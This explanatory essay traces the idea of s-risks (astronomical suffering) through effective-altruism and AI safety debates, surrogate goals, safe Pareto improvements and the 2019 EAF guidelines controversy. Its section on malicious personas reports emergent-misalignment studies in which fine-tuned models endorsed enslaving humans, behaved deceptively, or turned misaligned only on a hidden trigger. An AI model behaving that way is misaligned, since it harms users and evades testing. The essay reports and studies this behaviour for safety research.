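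Gloor imagined a 10% chance that life continues on Earth much as it is now and a 10% chance that settlers fill space with suffering, to show why people with downside-focused views should concentrate on the worst cases. Turning every future of the first kind into a paradise would prevent much less suffering than lowering the chance of the second kind by one percentage point. This conclusion depends on the bad future being vastly larger and not too improbable, and Gloor chose both probabilities for illustration.

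He thought it at least 80% likely that a nuclear or biological catastrophe would only delay space settlement, because the survivors would eventually rebuild. Preventing all such catastrophes would therefore make settlement somewhat more likely, which would increase the risk of suffering on a cosmic scale. But it would also make the world more stable and could prevent a rebuilt civilisation with worse values. He tentatively judged that, from a downside-focused point of view, the harm outweighed these benefits, though he admitted that he felt least knowledgeable about this part of the essay.

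Gloor told downside-focused altruists not to increase extinction risks, and said that preventing extinction could be part of a fair compromise with everyone else. He also pointed out that people can combine a concern for suffering with duties to respect what others want, and most people want humanity to continue.

He was more positive about AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their designers intend. An AI that is indifferent to suffering might both kill everyone and create miserable minds, so preventing it could serve both clusters. But he worried about a "near miss", in which researchers get an AI's goals almost right. For instance, an AI told to create as many happy minds as possible might misunderstand happiness and create vast numbers of minds that suffer. He judged alignment work roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers ignored such dangers, and strongly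 positive if they took care to avoid the worst failures. He recommended AI policy work with fewer reservations, because careful and cooperative development would be good from either point of view.

### The search for common ground

In his 2023 guide, DiGiovanni divides the case for making s-risks a priority into three premises: that we should try to improve the long-term future, that preventing intense suffering should be among our main aims, and that the best way to do so is to avoid the worst outcomes. Only the second premise is mainly about values. He supports it with several views besides negative utilitarianism, including the asymmetry about creating lives and the belief that we have a basic duty not to take foreseeable risks of terrible outcomes for others.

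A later EA Forum essay on the challenges of s-risk reduction goes further in identifying shared aims. It takes the medical idea of risk factors, which make many diseases more likely, and applies it to society. Sadistic leaders and a breakdown of cooperation could make both extinction and s-risks more likely, and could also cause plenty of suffering in the near term. People who disagree about which of these outcomes matters most can still work together to reduce the shared risk factors.

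This is sensible advice for choosing projects, but it makes the special importance of s-risks harder to see. Someone can support international cooperation for many other reasons without ever thinking about astronomical suffering. And where the aims diverge, as they do over helping civilisation rebuild after a collapse, common ground doesn't help decide which aim to put first.

Sceptics can also point out that most people who prioritise s-risks still hold suffering-focused views. The Forum essay concedes that many of them probably do, and that they think at least some future suffering cannot be made up for. Knutsson and Vinding, two of the most active writers on the subject, openly hold such views. If the arguments from neglect and moral uncertainty were as strong as advocates claim, one might expect them to have persuaded more people who give happiness and suffering nearly equal weight.

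Advocates answer that people can have reason to support the work without sharing the motives of those who do it. A Kantian or a virtue ethicist can also want to prevent disasters with enormous numbers of victims. This is true, but it shows only that they should value the work, not that they should put it first. DiGiovanni himself allows that reducing s-risks "might not be the top priority of most moral views". A person who gives happiness and suffering nearly equal weight would need a much gloomier forecast than most effective altruists hold, or evidence that a little money can prevent a great deal of suffering, to justify making it their top priority.

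## How did AI safety researchers respond to the idea?

AI safety researchers generally accepted that an AI could do something worse than kill everyone, but few worked mainly on preventing it. Some thought s-risks were too unlikely or too hard to reduce, and others expected ordinary research on safe AI to deal with them. The Foundational Research Institute gradually became an AI safety group. Its researchers helped write a 2026 paper in *Nature* on language models that become malicious, but the abstract doesn't mention s-risks.

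### Two threads on LessWrong

A link to FRI's founding essay, posted on LessWrong in October 2016, drew four comments. The next year Kaj Sotala posted a link to the text of Max Daniel's talk, which made much the same case, and it drew 106. One reader thought the catchy name in the title had helped, since earlier essays had obscured the point with words like "computronium" (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible). Lukas Gloor admitted that he and David Althaus had deliberately written the 2016 essay in a balanced way, so it made no very strong claims.

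A regular called cousin_it was shaken by the talk and asked why everyone shouldn't work on s-risks. He pictured the possible superintelligences as a landscape. Most would simply kill us, and these form a flat plain. A benevolent AI is a tall, thin peak, surrounded by a far deeper pit of AIs that are almost benevolent. He said he would rather have the plain if we are more likely to fall into the pit than to reach the peak.

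Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, raised the most detailed objections. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than other existential risks and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps ten times less effective. By these estimates, s-risk work is the better choice only for someone who thinks an s-risk outcome would be more than 1,000 times worse than other existential catastrophes. Christiano agreed that anyone who thought it would be a million times worse should worry mainly about s-risks, but he thought people reached such ratios through a mistake about averages.

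Suppose there is an even chance that hell is two million times as bad as extinction or equally bad. On average, hell is then about a million times as bad. But we could instead ask how bad extinction is compared with hell. It is either one two-millionth as bad or equally bad, which averages to about half as bad, so hell now seems only twice as bad as extinction. The result depends on which outcome we use as the unit, so neither average is enough to establish how much worse hell is.

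Christiano also doubted that most of Daniel's scenarios would produce the worst kind of suffering. An AI that creates miserable workers by accident isn't trying to make them as miserable as possible, and he thought even a negative utilitarian should worry almost entirely about suffering that somebody is trying to maximise. Of the scenarios in the talk, only conflict seemed to him likely to lead to that. The best remedy he could think of was to make civilisation harder to extort, but he considered this less urgent than alignment.

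Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that pleasure needn't take more energy to produce than pain. He later said that pain is easier to produce today because of how evolution works. Animals look for shortcuts to pleasure, so evolution has made the shortcuts less rewarding, for example by making food less pleasant when we are full. It hasn't limited pain in the same way, because no animal looks for shortcuts to pain. Someone with full control over a digital mind wouldn't face these limits on pleasure. This is a good reason not to judge future minds by ours, but we can't predict from it which kind people will build.

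Other commenters thought a superintelligence would quickly take sole control, leaving nobody for it to fight. Sotala answered that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees and still live in many competing groups. Wei Dai, another regular commenter, thought a well-designed AI could eventually stop astronomical suffering wherever it occurred, so preventing s-risks wasn't very different from other work on existential risk. He conceded that the field might now be large enough for some people to specialise.

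The participants disagreed about whether the idea was new. One said s-risks had long been conventional wisdom on LessWrong, and mentioned an infamous scandal over one class of them. Sotala remembered the scandal, but said people had either refused to discuss the subject again or complained about how others had handled it. He couldn't recall anyone concluding that such risks deserved separate study.

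### Keeping an AI's goals away from their opposite

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that an AI's design should be very different from any design that would lead to a "fate worse than death". If an AI's goals exactly matched what people value, a single error that reversed the sign of those goals would make it work towards what people would hate most.

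One of his suggestions was to have an early AI learn from human trainers who give the same label to death and to everything worse than death. The table uses invented scores to show why this helps.

| Future | AI with full human values | Same AI, sign reversed | AI with one label for all disasters | Same AI, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | +100 | −100 | +1 | −1 |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
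| Hell | −100 | +100 | −1 | +1 |

After the error, the AI with full human values tries to create hell. The other AI aims for a disaster, but it has no reason to prefer hell to extinction, and killing everyone is probably easier. The rule's drawback is that even when the second AI works properly, it can't tell that extinction is less bad than hell, so its operators can't rely on it to choose between them.

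Yudkowsky also worried that an AI able to identify the worst possible future could be extorted with threats to create it. He considered making the AI regard a decoy, a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it, as the worst thing in the universe. If the AI's goals were then reversed, it would fill the universe with paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Extortionists would also threaten it with paper. But Yudkowsky expected the AI to realise that nobody would have a reason to make the paper unless the AI hated it, and to leave that hatred out of its successor. He preferred to start with AIs that do limited tasks, avoid side effects their operators haven't approved, and never contain a full description of human values.

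He didn't think designers could keep an AI as far from causing extinction as from causing mass suffering, since any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its limits failed. He thought mass suffering was easier to avoid because most simple goals would lead an AI to kill us, and only a few would lead it to keep us alive and miserable. Even if the chance of that outcome was tiny, he thought it reasonable to stay well clear of it because it would be so terrible.

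MIRI never made s-risks a main focus. ignoranceprior and colleagues say that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, studied their prevention "to a much lesser extent" than the two s-risk organisations. By the time of its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) had prioritised policy and communications over technical alignment and aimed to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Its stated reason was that misaligned AI would destroy humanity, though a shutdown would also hold off s-risks from AI while it lasted.

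Yudkowsky's rule kept coming up in arguments about whether alignment research is good from the standpoint of s-risks. An October 2021 EA Forum discussion, *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, addressed the worry that preventing extinction makes some s-risks more likely. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he basically agreed with Yudkowsky's article. Another participant asked whether teaching AIs to learn human values was therefore dangerous. A defender of alignment research thought it reduced s-risks on balance, partly because suffering minds are a very specific arrangement of matter, though he said he had no conclusive argument. He also doubted that anyone was still trying to give an AI all of human values.

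### How a surrogate goal deflects a threat

FRI had begun writing about AI before it published its essay on s-risks. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, pointed out that the amount of suffering after an uncontrolled AI destroys humanity could still vary enormously. He recommended "fail-safe" measures, an early version of the worst-case AI safety that he and Althaus proposed later that year. The report's original subtitle suggested these might be "our top intervention", but a later version only argued in favour of them. In November 2016 another essay from the group, *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, argued for working on AI because of lock-in, since advanced AIs would probably be better than humans at preserving their goals.

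One of the group's most distinctive technical ideas is the "surrogate goal", a kind of decoy for threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. Baumann's post was a runner-up for the AI alignment prize. The same page credits Yudkowsky with independently considering a similar idea.

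Suppose a rival demands 30 units of resources from an AI and threatens to torture simulated people if it refuses. The AI regards the torture as a loss of 50 units. It usually gives in, but one time in five the two sides misjudge each other and the rival carries out its threat. The AI's average loss is:

(0.8 × 30) + (0.2 × 50) = 34

Now suppose that before any of this happens, the AI hands over to a successor with the same goals and one extra. The successor hates steel cubes, and it regards the manufacture of a million of them as a loss of 51 units. The rival does slightly better by threatening to make cubes than by threatening torture, so it threatens to make cubes. The successor gives in as often as before and pays the same 30 units. When negotiations fail, the rival makes a million cubes and nobody suffers. By the original AI's values, which don't include cubes, the average loss is:

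(0.8 × 30) + (0.2 × 0) = 24

The rival still gets 24 units on average. If making cubes costs it no more than running the torture simulations, it has lost nothing.

This works only if the rival believes the successor really hates cubes. If the rival suspects a trick, it will go back to threatening people. The successor must also make the same concessions as before. If it refuses more often because cubes are harmless, the rival has a reason to ignore the surrogate. Yudkowsky's objection to decoys also applies, since the successor might decide to stop hating cubes. But then the rival would threaten people again, which gives the successor a reason to keep the surrogate.

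### FRI becomes an AI safety group

By 2019 the group was working mainly on conflict between advanced AI systems, the only scenario in Daniel's talk that Christiano had thought could lead to the worst suffering. Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics, wrote most of the group's new research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. According to its preface, s-risks might come from malevolence, accidents or conflict, and the group considered those from conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected. The Effective Altruism Foundation quoted the preface in its plans for 2020.

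The agenda's questions included whether there would be one dominant AI or several, how AIs could make promises that others would believe, and how they could bargain without destructive conflict. Some questions, such as whether AIs that learn by trial and error can learn to cooperate, could be studied through experiments on existing systems. The group considered sadism and hatred very important, but left them out because they didn't fit the agenda's scope.

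A reader on LessWrong asked Clifton whether concern about s-risks led to different technical goals. He replied that it changed which problems seemed most urgent and made people more alert to the "near misses" that Gloor had warned about. But he had tried to choose research that would also be valuable to people with other priorities. This made it easier for other researchers to use the work without sharing his concern about s-risks.

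The Effective Altruism Foundation acknowledged that people focused on extinction and those focused on s-risks had hardly collaborated before 2018, although both groups worried about AI. In May 2019 it held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 researchers from institutions including DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Attendees rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and said, on average, that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. They were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, since they had agreed to spend two and a half days discussing it, so these encouraging ratings may not be representative. The foundation also said it had fallen short of its goals for written research that year.

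When FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020, the foundation also stopped using its own name in public. That name didn't describe its activities well, and people easily confused it with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, also covered the subject in a podcast episode called *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*. Sotala had worked for MIRI and was by then an associate researcher at FRI.

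### Are alignment researchers better placed to do the work?

In 2023 Gloor appealed directly to alignment researchers. He said that he and his colleagues had begun working on s-risks because such outcomes would be overwhelmingly bad by their values, without first checking whether anyone could do much about them. He therefore saw no particular reason to expect the people most worried about s-risks to be the best at reducing them. In his view, the most promising methods required understanding how advanced AI systems work and how companies train them, and alignment researchers understood this better than he did.

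Gloor acknowledged that forecasting the distant future in enough detail to prevent a disaster there is close to hopeless. But he thought that agents are more predictable than events, because they keep pursuing their goals across many circumstances. Influencing the goals of the first powerful AIs may therefore influence what happens centuries later. He suggested building in Yudkowsky's separation and avoiding AIs with spiteful or sadistic motives. He also worried that AIs with "little to lose" might bargain recklessly. For example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would rate a human utopia as roughly as bad as an empty universe.

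Gloor rejected the view that alignment research already deals adequately with s-risks. He argued that progress in alignment might replace AIs whose goals are nothing like ours with near misses, whose goals are close to ours but still wrong, and that some of these could be worse. He also argued that people who expect alignment to fail can still try to influence what kind of misaligned AI we get. He was unsure whether alignment research made s-risks more or less likely overall, but he expected it to affect them less than measures aimed directly at s-risks would. He therefore thought altruists could support both and still reduce s-risks on balance.

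Gloor's argument about skills is convincing, but comparative advantage also depends on what someone would have to give up. An alignment researcher who thinks AI may well kill everyone within a decade gives up a lot by changing subject, and Gloor acknowledged that such sacrifices and people's own values would affect the decision. Mostly he asked researchers only to watch for opportunities and get in touch if they had ideas.

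CLR moved in the direction he recommended. Its *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed testing AI systems for tendencies to make large threats, escalate conflicts and recommend harsh punishments. Taylor and Cook (February 2025) wrote in *2025 Plans* that many promising ways to reduce s-risks involved working through the AI safety community, the leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes. They wanted CLR to be known as a leader in one relevant research area by the end of the year, and planned to put most of its research effort into work that outsiders could easily understand and assess.

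### Safe Pareto improvements

One of CLR's two agendas in 2026, on safe Pareto improvements, generalises surrogate goals. A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines a *safe* one as a change to the way agents bargain that makes them all better off whatever their original strategies were. This is useful because the agents don't have to agree on what a fair deal would be, which they might fail to do.

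He is worried about AIs that can bind themselves to a demand before they know what others have done. For example, two AIs might each commit a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource, and by the time they learn that their demands conflict, neither can back down. If they had agreed beforehand to simulate a war and accept the result, they could have avoided fighting a real one. Brian Tomasik had feared that war simulations might contain soldiers who suffer, so this simulation would have to be too crude for that.

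AIs clever enough to cause a catastrophe might also be clever enough to adopt such agreements by themselves. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but also that someone might rule out the option by mistake. Suppose developers, for good reasons, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then kills everyone, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could have prevented this by adding an exception.

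A more difficult problem is that insurance encourages risk-taking. An AI that knows failed negotiations will end in a harmless simulation may demand more, and its rivals may therefore refuse to take part. One possible condition is that each AI must make the same demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies AIs that can make their commitments depend on each other's. DiGiovanni reports in the agenda that, under the paper's assumptions, each AI prefers to take part and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. But the result requires the AIs to commit independently and to verify exactly how the others would have behaved in different circumstances. These are demanding requirements for rivals, and CLR is looking for weaker assumptions.

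The group also plans to test whether current language models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and to write a pitch for technical staff at AI companies. So far the work depends on very few people. The *Summer Update 2026* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says "very limited capacity" was holding the work back, and announces a four-week online course in August to train more people. The idea has reached other researchers who study cooperation between AIs, partly through people CLR has trained. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) featured a March talk on safe Pareto improvements by a doctoral student who had been a CLR summer fellow.

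### Malicious personas

Clifton's agenda had left out motives for causing suffering without conflict, such as sadism, spite and a taste for punishment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's other agenda, the *Model Persona Research Agenda*, covers them. Staff write that they still worry about conflict but now study these motives too, and that if an AI does end up misaligned, they would rather it were indifferent to people than malicious.

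A "persona" is a set of traits that tend to occur together in the text a language model learns from. For example, people who boast about one kind of cruelty often approve of other kinds. If a company trains a model to show one trait in the set, the model may start to show the rest, including in situations nobody trained it for. This could help or harm, and CLR hopes to use it to give models good character in circumstances their developers can't foresee.

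The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which CLR researchers helped to discover. Jan Betley, CLR's Niels Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write code with security holes without telling the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or behaved deceptively. The researchers published the finding first at the machine-learning conference ICML and then in *Nature*, under the title *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Models gave misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases, though every model sometimes behaved well.

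When the researchers altered the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the models didn't become broadly misaligned. The bad code alone therefore doesn't explain the change. The apparent motive for writing it also seems to matter, which fits the idea that the model is learning what kind of character would write the code. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so ordinary testing could have missed the problem.

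Even harmless material can have a similar effect. In a study that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists among its outputs on its *Research* page, researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. After this training, 15.9% of its answers to the original test questions were misaligned. CLR researchers have also helped to develop a partial remedy called "inoculation prompting". They tell the model to show the bad trait during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, training is less likely to change the model's general character.

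These results weaken one of Yudkowsky's reassurances. He thought an AI was unlikely to create hell because most simple goals would lead it merely to kill us. But a language model learns from human writing, which includes many cruel characters, and the experiments show that training can accidentally bring out something like one of them. A model that gives nasty answers in a chat window is still very far from a powerful AI whose goal is to make people suffer. Nobody has shown that such a system would keep the traits seen in these experiments or act on them.

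### Did the concept travel with the work?

Neither the ICML abstract nor the *Nature* abstract mentions s-risks or astronomical suffering. The *Nature* abstract presents the finding as a reason to develop "a mature science of alignment". CLR's research page also has the abstracts of five other papers on model personas from 2025 and 2026, and none of them uses the term. Abstracts are short and scientists often leave their wider motives out of them, so the omission is weak evidence about what the researchers care about. Still, someone who discovers emergent misalignment through these abstracts will learn that narrow training can make a model malicious, but not that some of the researchers were worried about astronomical suffering.

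The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s s-risk motive is much easier to find when it is recruiting. Its *CLR Summer Research Fellowship 2026* notice describes the persona research as "s-risk-motivated empirical AI safety research". Other researchers study malicious models for their own reasons. Some have trained language models to show "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism), a subject close to CLR's concern with sadism, and present this work as a way to understand misalignment.

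The difference in motive could affect what people work on next. For CLR, one of the most important goals is to make sure that an AI that has escaped human control is indifferent rather than sadistic. An AI company wants its chatbot not to recommend cruelty, but it has much less reason to spend money on CLR's goal, because by the time an AI escapes, the company has already failed.

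## Did the 2019 communication guidelines suppress suffering-focused views?

In 2019, managers of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) asked people who wrote about s-risks not to promote the belief that the future will probably contain more bad than good. Nick Beckstead of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wrote a companion document asking other longtermists to pay more attention to future suffering. Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1,000,000 that July.

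EAF's guidelines deliberately discouraged people from defending a belief that often goes with suffering-focused ethics. "Suppress" is a stronger word, and the guidelines' main critic, Simon Knutsson, doesn't describe any text that an author withdrew because of them. Neither organisation would tell him whether the grant depended on the guidelines.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Managers of EAF and FRI write the first version of their guidelines |
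| 3 July 2019 | Beckstead makes the last update to his |
| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy awards the grant |
| 18 July 2019 | Stefan Torges, co-executive director of EAF, sends both documents to Knutsson |
| 29 July 2019 | Knutsson proposes that FRI remove him from its website |
| 10 September 2019 | EAF updates its guidelines |
| 16 October 2019 | Knutsson publishes his criticism |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy and EAF decline to answer his questions |
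| December 2019 | EAF decides to make the guidelines public |
| 2021 | EAF's successor extends its commitment |

Knutsson no longer had access to the July version of EAF's guidelines, and EAF wouldn't give it to him. He suspected that the September version was milder because he had complained about the earlier one. The quotations and comparisons below use the September text.

### Three beliefs that EAF thought dangerous together

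Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, addressed effective altruists who wanted to reduce suffering in the long-term future. They feared that a reader might conclude that human extinction would be a good thing and try to cause it, or sabotage other people's efforts to prevent it. They thought this most likely among people who held three beliefs at once:

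1. **Negative future.** On its present course, civilisation will probably produce more disvalue than value.
2. **Naive consequentialist unilateralism.** One should always do whatever has the best expected results by one's own lights, even against common sense and the values of nearly everyone else.
3. **Taking ideas seriously.** One should act on one's explicit beliefs literally, in creative and unconventional ways.

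EAF already discouraged the second belief. Its managers considered the third a core idea of effective altruism and didn't want to discourage it in general. So they proposed reducing advocacy for the first.

This reasoning works equally well whether or not the first belief is true. An author who followed it would withhold a claim because of what a few readers might do with it, which is normal for instructions for making a weapon but unusual for a position in ethics.

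The first belief, that the future will contain more disvalue than value, can also come from moral views rather than pessimistic forecasts. Someone who expects far more happiness than suffering will still believe this if she gives suffering enough weight, and a strict negative utilitarian believes it about any future with suffering in it. People with strongly suffering-focused views therefore can't easily explain what those views imply about the long-term future without promoting the claim that EAF wanted to promote less. Vollmer and colleagues said that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expected the future to be very positive "on empirical grounds", which suggests that much of the pessimism that worried them must have come from moral views.

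### What EAF asked writers to do

The first request was to consider, before publishing, whether anyone, including people who heard the ideas second-hand, could conclude that extinction might be worth causing. Vollmer and colleagues generally recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. They asked authors to reconsider publishing a text if its core praised efforts to increase extinction risk, drew attention to the option of destroying the world or suggested methods. Those authors could instead send the text privately to other researchers, as EAF had done to raise awareness of s-risks.

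Writers who still wanted to discuss fundamental questions were to "go beyond academic norms" in presenting the best arguments against their own position, and to mention where appropriate that many effective altruists accept those arguments. The suggested references included Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. The remaining requests were to promote cooperation and compromise, and to describe suffering graphically only where the point required it.

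The guidelines applied to all public communication, from social media to scholarly publications. EAF phrased them as encouragement and did not claim the right to speak for everyone with suffering-focused views. However, Knutsson understood from talking to Torges that the guidelines were binding on anyone EAF or FRI employed or funded. The managers said that anyone who advocated violence in the name of doing good was unwelcome in the community, though they knew of no specific instance of wrongful aggression.

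They also had their own reasons to be careful. They thought an attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire, and could well increase suffering. Even a reputation for wanting extinction could shut EAF out of AI alignment research and drive away donors and recruits. These are good reasons to condemn violence and to avoid sounding as if one would welcome it, but weaker reasons to avoid a whole line of argument, especially as the authors gave no estimate of how much avoiding it would reduce the danger.

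### What Beckstead asked of everyone else

Beckstead (2019) wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* mainly for organisations in the effective altruism community. Five of them endorsed the document: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman also endorsed it.

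Beckstead wanted writers to acknowledge that the long-term future might contain significant tragedy or suffering even if humanity survives, for instance because of conflict between AI systems. He also told them not to give the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor had complained about that impression three years earlier, so FRI's argument on this point had reached some influential people.

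| | EAF, to suffering-focused writers | Beckstead, to other longtermists |
|---|---|---|
| **How good the future will be** | Reduce advocacy for the belief that it will be bad overall | Acknowledge that it could turn out badly; don't imply that survival guarantees a near-perfect future |
| **Moral disagreement** | Present some of the best arguments against your own view and say how widely effective altruists accept them | Point out assumptions the other side may reject, such as the high value of many flourishing future generations |
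| **Other people's priorities** | Acknowledge work on preventing extinction and on ensuring a flourishing future | Consider mentioning work that isn't about extinction, such as preventing AI arms races |
| **S-risks** | Write about practical ways to reduce them | Mention ideas for reducing astronomical harms, if three conditions hold |
| **Reading** | Consider citing Beckstead, Shulman, Bostrom, MacAskill and others | Read four texts on s-risks and related views |
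| **Feedback** | Ask people who hold different views, and Vollmer or Gloor | For foundational work, consider asking someone who knows the s-risk perspective, such as Vollmer or Gloor |
| **If cooperation and honesty conflict** | Choose honesty | Choose the truth |

Most rows are roughly balanced. The top row isn't, because Beckstead asked his readers only to add things, while EAF asked its readers to add some things and hold back another. Neither asked longtermists to cut back on promoting the belief that the future will be enormously good, though a naive consequentialist with that belief might also do something terrible to protect a future worth trillions of lives. Beckstead did warn that discussing cosmic stakes in consequentialist terms could lead people to cause real harm, and he recommended citing work on moral uncertainty and moral trade to counter this.

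He was also more specific than EAF about what honesty allowed. He told readers not to cite work they thought didn't deserve it, support proposals they found unpromising or discuss hypotheses they considered too implausible. A longtermist who thought s-risks extremely unlikely could therefore follow the guidelines while hardly mentioning s-risks. EAF told its readers not to lie or distort their views and trusted them to choose suitable references, but gave no comparable list.

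Beckstead explained that the request to mention ideas for mitigating astronomical harms is in bold because it was especially important to EAF. It is also the most heavily qualified of his requests. He asked writers to do this only if they felt comfortable and thought it plausibly helpful, the audience was likely to be receptive, and they followed EAF's guidelines.

### Did the grant depend on the guidelines?

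Open Philanthropy's public grant page, *Effective Altruism Foundation*, lists Beckstead and his colleague Claire Zabel as the grant's investigators. The money was for research and general operations over two years. It averaged $500,000 a year, about half of EAF's 2020 budget of $994,000.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared the goal of preventing suffering but had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work, because speculative and suffering-focused ideas could be counterproductive unless people communicated them carefully. The grant page doesn't mention either set of guidelines, but a major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share.

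In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation (2019) said it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. So the guidelines and the grant were related, but the public documents are consistent with two explanations. Open Philanthropy may have made the grant because EAF had already addressed its concerns, or it may have required EAF to address them as a condition of the grant.

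EAF had written the first version of its guidelines by March, four months before the grant was awarded. It had moved away from public moral advocacy even earlier, in response to feedback from other effective altruists. This makes it less likely that the grant alone caused the change, but doesn't rule out influence, since discussions about a grant can begin long before the award.

Knutsson wrote to Open Philanthropy on 31 October and 5 November 2019 to find out more. His questions included:

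- whether Open Philanthropy had explicitly or implicitly made the grant conditional on EAF writing or distributing guidelines;
- whether anyone there had told EAF that guidelines would make a grant larger or more likely;
- whether Beckstead had tried to influence EAF's text, and if so whether he did it as part of his job;
- whether Open Philanthropy had tried to influence what other grantees wrote about ethics or the future.

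According to Knutsson, a communications officer replied that the organisation had nothing to add beyond the grant page. Knutsson also asked Torges, among other things, whether Beckstead had wanted EAF to recommend his dissertation. Torges first answered that he couldn't share more information, and later that EAF wasn't interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson summarised these replies rather than quoting them because nobody had told him whether he could publish them.

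Beckstead did contribute to at least one part of EAF's document. A footnote credits him with examples of which acts the rule against violence covers. Robbing a bank at gunpoint for charity breaks the rule, but nonviolently stealing a laptop for charity doesn't. The credit shows that the two sides shared drafts or text, but not who wanted writers to avoid pessimism.

### Knutsson's charge of hidden influence

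Knutsson, a former FRI researcher, was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University by 2019. In an essay on problems in effective altruism, Knutsson (2019) accused the people behind the guidelines of secretly shaping a public debate about ethics.

Knutsson's case is strongest when we consider a reader of philosophy who doesn't know that the guidelines exist. She assumes that authors defend the conclusions they find convincing and cite the works they find relevant. If several of them have agreed to say less about one conclusion and to cite its opponents more, she will underestimate how many people believe it. Beckstead had a position in this debate, since he had argued in his dissertation that the expected value of a long future is astronomically great. EAF recommended that dissertation, along with works by Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman, who had all endorsed the companion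 document. EAF then received a $1 million grant that Beckstead helped to investigate. Its managers also took the guidelines to people outside EAF, including university employees, who might later want funding from the same sources. Knutsson says he was told, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines.

He described three occasions on which EAF's managers approached people about particular pieces of work:

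- On 26 July 2019 Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson said no, and Torges didn't pursue it.
- Torges contacted a philosophy professor after learning of a seminar in which the professor would argue that it isn't unreasonable to think extinction would be good overall. Knutsson didn't know what Torges said.
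- Vollmer spoke to someone who was about to post a question on the EA Forum that quoted Knutsson's paper. He told Knutsson he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing.

The suggestion of a new title shows that EAF applied the guidelines to academic philosophy as well as to its own publications, though the suggestion was mild and none of this is censorship in the ordinary sense. The September text also links to Knutsson's paper, apparently as an example of writing that draws attention to the option of destroying the world. The paper is about whether classical utilitarianism is any better placed than negative utilitarianism to condemn killing everyone, which would be hard to discuss without mentioning the killing.

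Some academics were also uneasy about the arrangement. In another message on 26 July, Torges asked if he could tell "Nick", presumably Beckstead, that Knutsson didn't feel comfortable endorsing the guidelines as an academic. Torges compared this to the reservations of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. Beckstead's list of endorsers doesn't include the institute.

Knutsson's account of motives is less convincing. He didn't believe that fear of violence was the only motive, because the philosophers involved had promoted consequentialist views that can also justify killing. He suggested that Beckstead may have used the grant to spread his own views and suppress competing ones. He had no document that showed this, and he acknowledged that he lacked conclusive evidence for everything in the essay. He also reported who endorsed Beckstead's guidelines but wrote very little about what Beckstead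 asked them to do, which makes the arrangement look more one-sided than it was. He wrote that he ascribed no malicious intent to anyone at EAF or FRI, and that he thought Torges sincerely wanted to help those who suffer.

His complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Beckstead hadn't intended his document for publication, and EAF asked readers to check with Torges before sharing its own guidelines. Publishing both from the start would have let readers take the agreement into account. EAF came to agree with much of this, admitting in its plans for 2020 that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the full guidelines sooner.

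### Was it an even exchange?

When he first sent Knutsson the documents, Torges had defended the arrangement as likely to produce a "win-win outcome". EAF would promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", but he expected the overall debate to improve because more widely read texts would take EAF's perspective into account. He said EAF had already given input on important 80,000 Hours material and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, and that Beckstead had invited people to EAF's research retreat in May.

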